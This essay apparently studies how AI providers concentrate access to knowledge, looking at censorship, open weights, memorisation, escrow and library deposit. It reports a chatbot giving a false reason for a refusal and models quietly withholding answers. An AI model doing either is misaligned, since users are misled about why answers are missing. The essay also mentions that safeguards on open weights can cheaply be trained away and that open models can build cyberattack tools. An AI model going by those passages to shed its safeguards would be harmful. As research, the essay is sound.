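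The US government has more freedom as a customer. That same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office issued contract guidance in December. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only what agencies buy, and suppliers can meet part of it by disclosing their system prompts and test results. But neutrality is hard to define, so a cautious supplier may avoid whatever the current administration dislikes. If that supplier uses the same model weights for everyone, the answers the public gets could change too.

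The First Amendment offers the least protection when the government is the provider. The GSA can change the information people get from America.gov without a court order because the government owns the site.

### Whether few providers make censorship cheap

Suppose a government wants to keep people from learning about a scandal. The argument that AI makes this cheaper has four premises:

1. A censor has to reach everyone who can supply the knowledge.
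2. A few AI providers now supply much of it, so there are fewer to reach.
3. Each provider can withhold it cheaply from all its users.
4. Few users notice or look elsewhere.

The first two premises are about the chance that someone disobeys. If each of a thousand libraries has an independent 1 per cent chance of keeping a banned book, the chance that all of them give it up is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If each of three AI providers has a 30 per cent chance of defying the order, the chance that all three obey is 34 per cent (0.7³). The censor is far more likely to succeed with the three providers, even though each is thirty times as likely as a library to disobey.

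Libraries are not fully independent of one another, because they may all fear the same law and police force. A library that keeps a banned book also helps only the readers who can get to it, whereas one AI provider that defies a ban can serve a whole country. But having many providers doesn't necessarily make them independent. China has hundreds of registered AI services, and one instruction can reach all of them because they answer to the same regulator.

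The third premise is strong. Thirty training examples were enough to suppress most answers about Taiwan in a small model, and a filter or a line in a system prompt is even simpler. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule in a model applies to every new request, whereas social media censors have to deal with each post. But censorship this simple is also crude. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby bear an inscription praising Mao Zedong. Liu and colleagues add that a ruler who suppresses all criticism loses a source of news about corrupt officials and failing policies.

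Critics of the fourth premise can point out that people can turn to AI providers in other countries. This objection works well in an open society. Providers often withhold most about their own country's politics, so someone who suspects an American chatbot of withholding information about an American scandal can try a Chinese one, or the reverse. The objection works badly where a state blocks foreign services, as China has done with ChatGPT since early 2023. It is also weaker when models from several countries tend to avoid the same subject, as many did when the Oversight Board asked them to criticize the Thai king.

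A user who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, and researchers can count refusals over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) did so for three months using material from Wikipedia, and found rates from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. But many models withhold information without openly refusing, as R1 does with its stock answers. Liu and colleagues collected political replies from Chinese models and found that 23 per cent of those in Chinese dodged the request, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent of those in English.

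Even an open refusal can mislead users about the reason for it. When the Oversight Board asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a flyer against Turkey's president, it refused, saying it did not make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it had produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. A user who believed the explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the country mattered.

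Access to knowledge depended on a few gatekeepers before AI. Google has handled about nine in ten searches for years, and a handful of publishers dominated many countries' book trades. Governments used those bottlenecks too. In 1637 England's Star Chamber limited the number of master printers in London to about twenty, largely because twenty were easier to watch. But more knowledge survived such orders than would survive an order to a chatbot provider. Books already sold stayed on their owners' shelves, and a page that Google removes from its results usually remains at its address. A chatbot's answer has no address, so a person who never received it can learn the facts only if another source still carries them.

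Search companies have had longer than AI companies to develop disclosure practices. Google, for example, publishes figures on the removal requests it receives from governments. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose such requests too, and to tell users when a law or a government demand is the reason for a refusal.

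## Open weights as copies that cannot be recalled

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the restriction on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. But in early July only some American organisations could use Mythos, according to *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026).

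Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, because they had skipped one of the company's safety tests. Other people had already downloaded the files and soon put them back online.

Open weights therefore protect people against an order to a single provider and against that provider's bankruptcy. How much knowledge they protect depends on what they contain.

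### What a set of weights preserves

A model is a partial, unlabelled copy of its training corpus. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how partial the copy is by trying to extract 200 books from 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. Half were a random sample, and the researchers picked the rest to include famous books, obscure ones and some whose authors were suing Meta.

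The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as recovered if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, then moved ten characters along and repeated the test. Even from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, they recovered less than 2 per cent of most books. But it had memorised a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. The table uses a stricter standard and counts only passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent.

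| Model | First *Harry Potter* novel | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from the book's first few words. But for most books, their method could not help a library that had lost its copy, because it requires the original text both to write the prompts and to check the replies.

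Word-for-word recovery is a strict test, because a model may hold a book's facts without its wording. A model's capacity limits how much of either it can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can reproduce them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight). Other tests give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits from experiments with made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrives at about 0.8 with a different set-up.

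Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, can store 252 billion bits if the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model that size. Morris and colleagues tested none above 1.5 billion parameters. Meta reports training Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 trillion characters at four characters per token. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English, because it is so predictable, contains about one bit of information per character, so even an ideal compression program would need about 60 trillion bits to store the corpus.

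| | Billions of bits |
|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* (270,870 characters) | 0.00027 |
| 200,000 books of that length | 54 |
| What Llama 3.1 70B can store | 252 |
| Its training corpus | 60,000 |

The model therefore has room for about 0.4 per cent of its corpus, or 0.1 per cent if the true capacity is 0.8 bits per parameter. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the corpus contains repeated text, which adds little information. The model could store 200,000 short novels four times over if it stored nothing else. Most of Books3 is missing because the books share that space with everything else in the corpus.

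A model is more likely to retain text that is repeated in its training data. A famous novel appears in quotations, reviews and pirated copies all over the web, so a model is trained on its sentences many times. Weights therefore tend to preserve best what already exists in the most copies. That makes them a good backup for the date of the French Revolution but a poor one for a dam's maintenance records, which need an archive more because few copies exist.

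Isolated facts take up less space than prose. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and a hundred passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia. The largest open models now have more than a trillion parameters. But their developers don't train them to memorise a database, and the weights don't record where a fact came from, so a reader can't tell whether an answer is based on a court judgment, a joke on a forum or a guess.

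### Counting the copies

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts downloads of the leading open language models at about 2 billion by March 2026. This isn't the number of copies that exist, because automated programs download the same small model repeatedly, while a company may download a large one once and run it on thousands of machines. Nobody knows how many people kept the files, since nobody audits their disks.

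The downloads are also very uneven. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) gives figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Just 1.5 per cent of its model pages account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters have 83 per cent of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion have 1 per cent. Larger models can hold more knowledge, so the models that hold the most probably have the fewest copies. But even 1 per cent is a large number of downloads, and a few carefully kept copies are enough to preserve a good model.

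If Hugging Face closed, everyone who had downloaded a model could still run it, but newcomers would have to find another source. A smaller failure like this happened in August 2024, when the company Runway deleted its page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until people pointed them to other copies. Lambert and Brand note that other sites also distribute models, including ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face is American, so if either country's government ordered its own company's site to close, the other site would keep running.

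The models have fewer independent origins than one would guess from the number of model pages. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads of open models of all kinds became much less concentrated, especially in early 2024. Among language models, Alibaba's Qwen family has since become by far the most downloaded. Lambert and Brand count 942 million downloads for Qwen (46 per cent of the total) and 476 million for Meta's Llama (23 per cent). The effective number of model families is therefore at most 3.7, no matter how many families share the remaining downloads. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

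Many open models are derivatives, made by training a published model further. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives were based on China's Qwen models, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) puts the total number of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were tuned or converted versions of Chinese ones. Chinese families also made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices in research papers that used a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

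Open weights protect very well against the loss of a company, but much less against mistakes the company made before it released the model. If Alibaba went bankrupt, all 170,000 derivatives of Qwen would keep working. But if Qwen's training corpus had the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, most of the derivatives would probably repeat the error.

A company also can't correct copies it no longer controls, because it can't make anyone install the better version it publishes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that a person can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could therefore stay in use for years after the developer fixed the error.

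### What a model needs to keep working

The weights are useless without a program that implements the model's design and a table that matches its numbered tokens to pieces of text, since the model outputs only token numbers. Developers normally publish both with the weights, and the usual programs are open source, so a library could keep all three together.

Finding machines to run the copies is harder. The largest Chinese open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly as much as ninety laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a leading index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. In the report's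 survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named computing costs as a major challenge and 24 per cent named maintenance.

If the big providers failed, most people would use the best open models through whichever companies and public bodies had spare servers, rather than run them at home. Such a company could start within days because the weights are already available, and several could serve the same model. But they would all be competing for chips from the same few makers.

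A saved copy of a model's weights also goes out of date. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended in July 2024. They recovered nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations that had also appeared elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the subject. Suppose the correct answer changes each year for 5 per cent of the questions people ask. After five years, a model that began with every answer right would still have 77 per cent right (0.95⁵), and the other 23 per cent would be wrong with no sign of it. Retrieval can supply current answers if somebody keeps the documents up to date, though closed models may still have an advantage in using them. In Mozilla's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, against 41 per cent for the open DeepSeek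 V4-Pro.

### What fully open models add

Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Someone with only the weights can run the model, test it and train it further, but can't look up what data it was trained on.

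A few public and non-profit developers publish everything. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* comes with its data, code and methods. It covers more than a thousand languages and has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In November 2025, the American research institute Ai2 released *Olmo 3* with its whole development process, including a way to trace outputs back to training data. On 30 November 2026 it added five small models, Olmicro, and 1,707 snapshots taken during their training, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026).

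Suppose a fully open model gives 1913 as the year of the bridge. A researcher can search the corpus for the bridge, find the page with the two digits swapped, and check whether any other page gives the wrong year. With enough money, a university could retrain the model without that page. Researchers can also use the snapshots to see roughly when in training the error appeared. With open weights alone, the researcher could confirm that the model gets the year wrong but could only guess why.

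Published training data also let researchers check their own tests. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. They tested it on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers had published the 36 topics they had trained it to refuse. The program found more than 80 per cent of them, a figure no one could have calculated for a model whose training examples are secret.

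Apertus's developers took steps to prevent it from memorising its training text, so it is a worse copy of its corpus than Llama is of its own. This hardly matters for preservation, because anyone can keep Apertus's corpus itself.

The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as competitive with open models of the same size, but the strongest open models are more than ten times larger. Rebuilding even a 70-billion-parameter model from its data takes a great deal of computing power, so in an emergency people would still need the published weights first.

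### Removing built-in censorship

Anyone with the weights can try to train away refusals they disagree with. Perplexity, an AI search company, did this with DeepSeek's R1 and called the result R1-1776. The company tested the new model on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship left.

Rager and colleagues also ran their search program on a 70-billion-parameter version of the same model. The uncompressed version also did well, but the refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government came back in a compressed copy. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Perplexity's training seems to have suppressed the refusals without erasing them. This is a practical problem because people with modest computers are the most likely to run compressed copies.

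The study also found censorship in a 70-billion-parameter offshoot of R1 that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama. Users therefore can't assume a model is free of Chinese censorship just because it started from an American one.

Switching models may be easier than repairing one. Naseh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and it clearly refused only 13, most of them about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A user who distrusts one set of published weights can download another and compare the answers on a private machine, where no provider can add a filter.

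### Dangerous abilities spread too

A person who can train a model to stop refusing political requests can also train it to stop refusing to help with cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A provider that discovers such misuse on its own service can close the account, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop people from misusing their copies.

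The committee's main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry uses a broader set of tests and finds a slightly longer lag. The committee also describes a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. The reports are evidence that criminals use open weights, but they don't establish that the criminals would have failed without them.

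One reply is that a lag of several months gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with the stronger closed models before attackers have an equally good open one. This works for a large bank with a security team, but a small hospital may take longer than seven months to install a repair.

Another reply draws on the committee's own conclusion that Chinese developers gained much of their apparent progress by collecting answers from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If so, keeping weights private slows the spread of dangerous abilities but doesn't stop it. The committee would answer that this calls for better protection of closed models, and a slower spread is worth having anyway.

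The most important reply for fragility is that people don't need the newest model to find out what is known. A model can explain a court judgment or the causes of a famine without being able to break into a bank. The abilities that worry the committee belong to the latest and largest models, but models a year or two old would still give the public most of the protection against losing knowledge. The two sides could therefore agree on older weights while still arguing about new ones.

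### If the publishers stop

Nobody can recall published weights, but companies can stop publishing new ones. Potkin reports that in mid-2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones, with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. According to the House committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committee also notes that Zhipu is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not listed any Chinese developers over allegations that they copied American models on a large scale. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a milder plan to discourage companies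 from using Chinese models by making them disclose that use.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides a way to estimate what would be lost in a Chinese withdrawal. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of general ability. The results as of 3 December 2026 are below.

| Model | Score | Days behind |
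|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open) | 323 | 177 |

If every Chinese open model vanished, the best remaining open model would be about three months older by this measure. Mozilla similarly estimates the overall gap at about four months, and the Hugging Face report that 凤凰网 summarises puts it at two to five months. Existing Chinese weights would also stay in use after a withdrawal, so the immediate loss would be smaller still.

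The longer-term loss could be much greater. Open models fall a day further behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. If all developers stopped publishing open models, in five years the public would have models that were five years old and gave outdated answers. The American alternative, Ergo, came out only on 1 December and depends on the plans of one company.

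### Publishing older models after a delay

A company could sell access to a model while it is new and publish the weights when it is a year or two old. Elon Musk's xAI did this in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. If OpenAI did the same, it would satisfy the users who have asked for GPT-4o's weights. The practice would also let critics repeat experiments on retired models.

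Releasing a closed model's weights after two years would cost the developer little, since few customers pay for a model that old. At present it would also add little danger, because open models are only months behind closed ones and an attacker already has something better than a closed model from 2024. The public would gain a model from a different developer, trained on a different corpus, so some of its mistakes would be different too. That makes it more useful against distortion than another derivative of Qwen.

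That argument assumes that other developers will keep publishing. If they stopped, a two-year-old closed model might be stronger than any open one, and releasing it would give attackers something new. Potkin describes a more cautious arrangement that Chinese legal experts proposed in May 2026. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would have to pass a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside the country.

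A fixed delay also protects against some dangers better than others. Software companies repair flaws, so advice on attacking 2024 software loses much of its value by 2026. But instructions for making a pathogen would be about as dangerous after two years as on the first day, because human bodies don't get similar repairs. A developer that publishes old weights would therefore still have to test whether each model could give such instructions, and withhold any that could, however old.

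## Deposit of corpora and models in libraries and archives

Deposit means placing a copy of a corpus or model with an institution other than its maker, on terms that set who may use it and when. A company that considers a model too dangerous to publish could still deposit a copy with a library that keeps it locked up.

Legal deposit, the oldest form of deposit, requires publishers to give a national library a copy of whatever they publish. King Francis I imposed it on French printers in 1537, and many countries have since extended it to digital publications. CENL (2025), the association of Europe's national librarians, collected accounts of digital deposit from countries including Armenia, Belgium and Estonia. But the requirement covers only publications. France's 1992 law explicitly included expert systems and "other products of artificial intelligence", but only if their makers distributed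 them on a physical medium such as a disk. Such a rule doesn't cover a model that people use through a website, because only the owner has a copy.

In web archiving, the library copies public pages itself instead of waiting for a deposit. The remaining two forms depend on contracts. A closed archive takes in material and opens it only after an agreed event, such as the publisher's bankruptcy. In escrow, a third party holds material for named customers and releases it to them if their supplier fails.

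Companies already sell escrow for AI. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* describes a service that copies a customer's systems every day, checks the copy every month and releases it on terms the parties agreed in advance. The deposit can include the customer's system prompts, settings and tuned models, according to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*. But customers can't deposit weights they never received. A hospital that has built a booking assistant on OpenAI's model can protect its own instructions, but if it lost access to that model, it would need another one to run them on.

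### How CLOCKSS and Portico open a journal

CLOCKSS and Portico, the closed archives that copy scholarly journals, have had to work out in detail when an archive should open. A journal goes through CLOCKSS like this:

1. The publisher signs an agreement that gives CLOCKSS permanent preservation rights. It then lets CLOCKSS copy its website or sends the files.
2. Servers at three American universities take in the material separately, and CLOCKSS compares their copies to establish the correct version.
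3. Twelve libraries, from Stanford to Tokyo, each store a complete copy of the archive.
4. Their machines continually audit one another and repair any damage.
5. If the journal disappears from the web, the CLOCKSS board votes on whether to open it.
6. Staff extract the files, rebuild the pages and put them online at Stanford and Edinburgh under a licence that lets anyone republish them. They also redirect each article's DOI to the new address.

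CLOCKSS's *Access Policy* requires at least 75 per cent of the board to vote for opening a journal, with no more than two members against. Any three members can therefore block it, and the board includes publishers as well as libraries. If the publisher doesn't consent, the journal must also have been unavailable for six months. *Extracting Triggered Content*, CLOCKSS's undated guide for staff, reports that publishers had requested every opening up to then and that the technical work took two to four weeks. At that time, nobody had tested the procedure on an unwilling publisher.

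Portico converts files to standard formats when they arrive, while CLOCKSS keeps the originals and converts them only when it releases a title to readers. Portico's *Triggered content* lists four events that lead it to release a title: the publisher closes, it discontinues the title, it stops offering back issues, or its website fails for more than 90 days. Portico releases subscription journals only to its participating libraries, but CLOCKSS makes every title it releases free to everyone. For example, the society behind *BoneKEy Reports*, a journal about bone disease, suspended operations in late 2016, as Knowledgespeak reported, and CLOCKSS made the journal free to all. Portico has released it too, but its list doesn't mark the journal as open access.

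CLOCKSS's *Title List* showed 83 opened titles in August 2026, up from 64 in 2020. Portico now counts 219, up from 138. When Portico's count was 191, 163 of those titles were open access, according to the Society for Scholarly Publishing.

Both archives have also planned for their own failure. Knowledgespeak's *CLOCKSS formalises its Succession Plan to ensure perpetual preservation* reports that four of the twelve CLOCKSS libraries have agreed to carry on if the organisation ends. Portico's contracts let it name a non-profit successor. However, the twelve CLOCKSS copies are not fully independent, because the network has central control. CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations* acknowledges that an attack or mistake at the centre could affect all of them.

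An archive for AI providers would need different rules for when to open deposits. CLOCKSS and Portico open their copy of a journal when readers can no longer get it elsewhere. A chatbot that starts giving false answers is still available, so the same rule would not open the provider's deposit. The contract would have to let auditors examine the deposit while the provider was still in business.

### What a provider would have to hand over

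A library that wanted to rebuild or check a provider's knowledge would need six things. It could use some of them without the others.

| Deposit | Use by itself | What else it needs for full use |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Readers can look up facts and check answers | A model, to get answers in prose |
| List of texts used in training | Researchers can see what the developer included or left out | The texts, to trace an error to a page |
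| Weights | Almost none | Code to run them, and suitable machines |
| Code | Engineers can study the method | Weights to run the model, or texts to retrain it |
| Hidden instructions | Readers can see what the chatbot was told to refuse | Weights, to test what the instructions did |
| Dated record of answers | Anyone can show that an answer changed | Source texts, to show which answer was right |

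Checking a chatbot's answers therefore takes much less material than rebuilding the chatbot. With only the source texts and the dated answers, a library could show that a chatbot gave a bridge's opening year as 1931 when asked in March and as 1913 when asked in April, and that the town's records give 1931. The library could collect the answers itself by regularly asking the public service test questions.

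To rebuild the model, the library would need everything except the answers and the old weights. The texts would include the examples of good replies that developers use in later training, which aren't on any website. Instructions change often, so the library would need every version and the dates it was in use.

### What libraries hold so far

Libraries and researchers have begun to publish corpora that anyone may keep. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library. The collection contains 983,004 public-domain volumes, according to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*. The Common Pile, also released in 2025, has eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its makers trained two models on it that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama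 models of the same size. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias coordinates, has about two trillion tokens.

Harvard's book collection contains 1.6 per cent as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and Common Corpus contains about 13 per cent as many. Public-domain books are also mostly old, so a model trained only on Harvard's would be a poor guide to modern medicine.

Some national libraries train their own models. In 2020, Sweden's national library published a language model trained on books, newspapers and government documents. Norway's national library helped compare models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, and found that the copyrighted material improved them. CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (July 2026) asked every European national library to contribute to a white paper on such collections.

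Governments have concentrated on getting developers to list their training texts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, issued in July 2025, developers name large public datasets and, for pages collected from the web, list the top 10 per cent of domain names by volume. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. From a domain name, a librarian can learn that a company copied a newspaper's site but not which articles it copied, so the librarian can't use the list to trace an error. A US Senate bill would make companies tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they train on (Weld, 2026, *AI Cos. Would Have To Disclose Training Under Bipartisan Bill*).

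### A promise to keep old weights

Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, called for ways of retiring commercial models that would let research on them continue. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

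This makes a retirement reversible but doesn't give anyone access in the meantime. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models the company retired from its API in 2026 and states that requests to retired models fail. One of the eight, Claude Opus 3, is still available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

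The promise also ends if the company goes out of business. In a bankruptcy, creditors could sell the weights, and the buyer might not have to keep the old ones.

The essay *Proof of retention* points out that outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping such a promise. It proposes that companies register a digest of each model and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still have the file. Such schemes usually divide the file into blocks and test some at random. If a company had lost 1 per cent of the blocks, 460 random tests would have a 99 per cent chance of detecting the loss (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰). An outside auditor would first have to confirm that the registered file was the real model, since a company could otherwise register a file of zeros. Because the proof requires no second copy, it creates no new target for thieves, but it also can't restore a model lost to fire or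 bankruptcy.

### Whether librarians can catalogue the models

Open models should be the easiest to deposit because anyone may copy them, but a library also has to know what it is copying. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, examined 191,375 model pages on Hugging Face and 2,214 papers about small models and models derived from others. They scored the public evidence for each paper: which model family the work built on, what files its developers had released, and whether anything linked the paper to those files.

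| Evidence for the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one useful clue | 2,008 | 90.7% |
| A known model family, and at least code or a training recipe | 401 | 18.1% |
| A known family, a direct link, and files such as weights or data | 136 | 6.1% |
| A known family, a direct link, and several kinds of file or a full recipe | 50 | 2.3% |

The largest gap after the first row comes from missing files. Of the 401 papers, 265 came with code or a recipe but no weights or data. Even when the files exist, their origin may be unclear. An expert who checked 200 records could identify one main parent model in only 28 per cent, although 79 per cent gave enough evidence to name a family. A librarian could therefore catalogue most of them by family, but couldn't tell which ones had inherited a particular error.

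The study measured the public record and did not try to run the models, so a low score doesn't mean a model is lost. The study also left out large original models. Lu and colleagues recommend a catalogue record with seven fields, including the model's role, its relation to its parent, the files released and the licence. They think the websites, authors and libraries could fill it in together without a new central registry.

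*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) found that only 1.6 per cent of the models it assessed for maps and satellite images were in a permanent archive with a DOI. Most (96.8 per cent) were on the code-sharing site GitHub, where an owner can delete them at any time.

### Objections to deposit

Copyright limits what a library can collect and, even more, what it can show to readers. A commercial corpus contains millions of protected works, and some developers took books from pirate sites. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, so nobody can deposit those. But libraries already own many of the same books and could match them to a deposited list of the corpus's titles. American courts have held that copying books to build a searchable database is fair use, according to Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries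 Have The Playbook*, and American library associations argue that training a model is generally fair use too. Neither position lets a library give away whole books. Rights holders also want a say in the terms. ProLitteris, a society that collects fees for authors and publishers, reports that the Swiss government and parliament rejected a proposal by such societies when they amended the National Library Act.

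A corpus also contains personal data, such as home addresses and forum posts about illnesses. Archives usually protect such data by keeping records closed until enough time has passed. Britain, for example, closes census returns for a hundred years. European data protection law also makes some exceptions for archiving in the public interest. The library can record a chatbot's answers through its own test accounts, so it doesn't need users' private conversations. A leak from the corpus could still expose personal data, because nobody can screen trillions of words by hand before locking them away.

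Companies treat their corpora, and often their prompts, as trade secrets. A delay would help here too. British government records must go to an archive after 20 years (Canning and Jaillant, 2025, *AI to review government records*), but a list of training texts would lose most of its commercial value much sooner. Letting companies remove the sensitive parts would be worse. The US Copyright Office lets software companies black out trade secrets in the code they deposit, and the redacted code is enough to register ownership but useless for rebuilding the program.

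Weights are harder to store safely, because every extra copy protects against loss but gives thieves another target. If each of twelve libraries had an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 11 per cent. The libraries could encrypt the weights and divide the key into nine parts, any five of which would restore it. The key would survive the loss of any four parts, and a thief with four would learn nothing about it. The nine holders would have to be spread across several countries so that no government could order five of them to hand over their parts.

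Storage is cheap. *Proof of retention* estimates that keeping one large model for thirty years, with spare copies, would cost about $10,000, well under 0.1 per cent of the cost of training it. The largest Chinese open model released between January and July 2026 has 2.78 trillion parameters and would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A hundred models of that size would need roughly as much space as the 560 terabytes that Portico uses for 96 million articles plus its books and other collections. Staff, legal agreements and machines to run the models would cost far more than storage.

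The best-supported objection is that most lost material was never in an archive. Most of the small open-access journals that vanished had not joined one, and an AI archive that relied on voluntary deposit would probably miss small providers in the same way. Governments could make deposit compulsory for providers above a certain number of users, but that would still leave out the small ones. It would also miss material that providers never had. The Boston Public Library, for example, has digitised about three million of the tens of millions of newspaper pages it holds on microfilm, and the rest can't be in any training corpus until someone scans them.

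### A library with a corpus and no supercomputer

Suppose a provider closes and leaves a national library its whole pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, but no weights. Meta reported using about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text. A library with one server of eight such chips would need about a hundred years to do the same. If it rented enough chips at two dollars per chip-hour, roughly the going rate in 2025, it would pay $14 million. The library still could not reproduce the old model, because it would lack the examples used in later training.

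The library can make the corpus useful without training a model. About 60 terabytes of text fits on ordinary servers, and engineers could build a search index for it. An open model could then retrieve passages from the corpus and use them to answer questions, as America.gov does with government websites. Readers would get slower and perhaps clumsier answers than before, but they could check each answer against its source.

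The law might keep most readers from using the corpus. In Britain, for example, people generally have to visit a legal deposit library to read its digital deposits, and each library may show an item to only one reader at a time. Under similar rules, the library could put the public-domain part of the corpus online, but people would have to travel to use the rest. The closing provider might also have agreed to the deposit only if the archive stayed shut for a while. A six-month wait, like the one CLOCKSS applies to unwilling publishers, would be too long for someone who needed an answer that week.

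A deposited corpus would restore very little of what only the provider held. It would not contain unpublished results, customers' tuned models or solutions that people had reported only to the chatbot. It would also end at the last collection date, so other people would have to keep writing and archiving new material.

If the library wanted its own model, it could continue training a small open model on a selected part of the corpus. At the rate Meta reported for its 8-billion-parameter model, training on a collection the size of Harvard's would take the library's single server about four months. The search index would still work better for rare facts, such as a dam's maintenance records, because a model retains only a small part of its training data.

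## Several independent providers

People who can turn to a second provider get an answer right away if the first one fails, whereas a library can use a deposited corpus only after someone has built a way to search it. People who regularly ask both providers may also notice an error before either company does. They lose much of this benefit if premise 4 is right and providers tend to fail together.

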